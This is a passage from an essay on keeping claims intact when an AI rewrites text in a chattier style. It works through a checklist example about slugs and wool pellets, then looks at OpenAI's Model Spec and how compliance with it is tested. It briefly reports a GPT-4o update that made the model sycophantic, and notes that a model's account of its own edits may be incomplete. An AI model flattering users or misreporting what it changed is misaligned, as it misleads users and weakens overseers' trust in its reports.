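3. Have another model compare the output with the source, item by item, and look for additions.
4. If an item fails, correct it and check the whole list again. With steering, lower the strength.
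5. If the text still fails after a few attempts, use a neutral version that passes the same check, or the source's own wording.

The last step checks the neutral rewrite too, because it can also drop a qualifier such as "may". The fallback that Zhang and colleagues use instead treats the neutral answer as correct.

No single limit on steering strength would work for every model and style, since problems began at a strength near 10 in the translation experiment and about 0.15 in the emotional texts. It makes more sense to raise the strength only as long as the output passes the check.

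Suppose a user wants a short, chatty version of this invented passage: "In a survey of 212 gardeners, most said that slugs did less damage where they had spread wool pellets. The city council suggests that the pellets may help in wet summers. It did not measure crop yields." The user is happy with a friendly opening but wants no claims added or removed.

The model's first draft is "Good news! Wool pellets keep slugs away in wet summers. Just ask the 212 gardeners in the survey, who had less damage where they'd spread them."

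After the first check, the model writes, "Slugs after your lettuce? Wool pellets may help in wet summers, the city council suggests. In a survey of 212 gardeners, most said slugs did less damage where they'd spread them. Nobody has measured crop yields, though."

| Commitment | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| The survey covered 212 gardeners | kept | kept |
| Most of them agreed, not all | altered | kept |
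| The evidence is what they said | dropped | kept |
| Slugs did less damage near the pellets | kept | kept |
| The advice comes from the city council | dropped | kept |
| The pellets may help | altered | kept |
| The advice is about wet summers | kept | kept |
| The council did not measure yields | dropped | altered |

The first draft keeps three of the eight commitments. The second keeps seven, but the correction introduced an error. The draft's last sentence implies that nobody measured crop yields, while the source says only that the council didn't. Changing that sentence to "The council didn't measure crop yields, though" fixes the problem. Because a correction can introduce errors, the model has to check the whole list again after each one.

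The corrected version is chatty but no longer short, at 38 words compared with 26 in the first draft and 37 in the source. Much of the first draft's brevity came from leaving things out, so a user who wants a text that short has to accept some omissions.

### Telling the reader what changed

When translators can't avoid a loss, they can explain it in a note, as the English translators of *Max Havelaar* did with a Dutch proverb.

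A model could do the same if the gardener insists on a single sentence. It might write, "Wool pellets may help against slugs in wet summers, the city council suggests," and add, "This leaves out a survey of gardeners and the fact that the council did not measure crop yields." The note makes the answer longer, but the user can read the first sentence and then decide whether the rest matters.

Pref-Aligner already produces something similar. Its second step returns a short explanation of whether and how it changed the answer, which a developer could show to the user. However, a model's account of its own edits may be incomplete, so basing the note on the checklist results would be safer.

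The note should mention only lost or altered commitments, because few people would read a list of every changed word. It should appear next to the claim, since readers often skip a general warning at the top. A serious change, such as a wrong dose in a patient leaflet, needs correcting even if a note explains it clearly.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. One of its rules is that personalization "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". Guidelines are the weakest instructions in the document, and a user can override them without meaning to, even through past conversations. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. The rule therefore protects content only where the relevant principle ranks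 above a guideline. It applies to ChatGPT, and OpenAI encourages but doesn't require other developers to follow it.

The Model Spec used to contain more advice about style. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* announced an earlier version, which had a section on the default warm and empathetic style and how to adapt it. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update retires much of the detailed style guidance. It also adds a section on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

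Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the "red line" principles, which include the limit on personalization, had not changed. He reports that under the new section, models should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of a request, and should use this information silently or naturally when possible. Silent use is sensible for a preferred tone, since users don't need to be reminded of their preference in every reply. It would be a bad rule for omissions, and the Spec's emphasis on being truthful about what the model does is a reason to disclose them.

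Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A model with an honest character might keep a hedge even when no rule requires it, but outsiders can more easily test whether a model follows a specific rule.

On its Alignment Blog, OpenAI describes a test of whether its models follow the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response from 1 to 7 against the Spec and a set of criteria for that prompt, and OpenAI takes the median of five grades. The test could catch a false statement in a friendly answer, but it grades one response at a time, so it can't show whether the friendly style caused the error. It could also miss that a warning was dropped if the criteria don't mention that warning.

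Researchers outside the companies also test models against such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that significant gaps remain between what developers promise and what their models do. For example, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification.

The breakage rate that Okite and colleagues measured is fairly close to a direct test of whether changing the style changes the substance. But the OpenAI models they tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now old, and the study didn't include any version of Claude.
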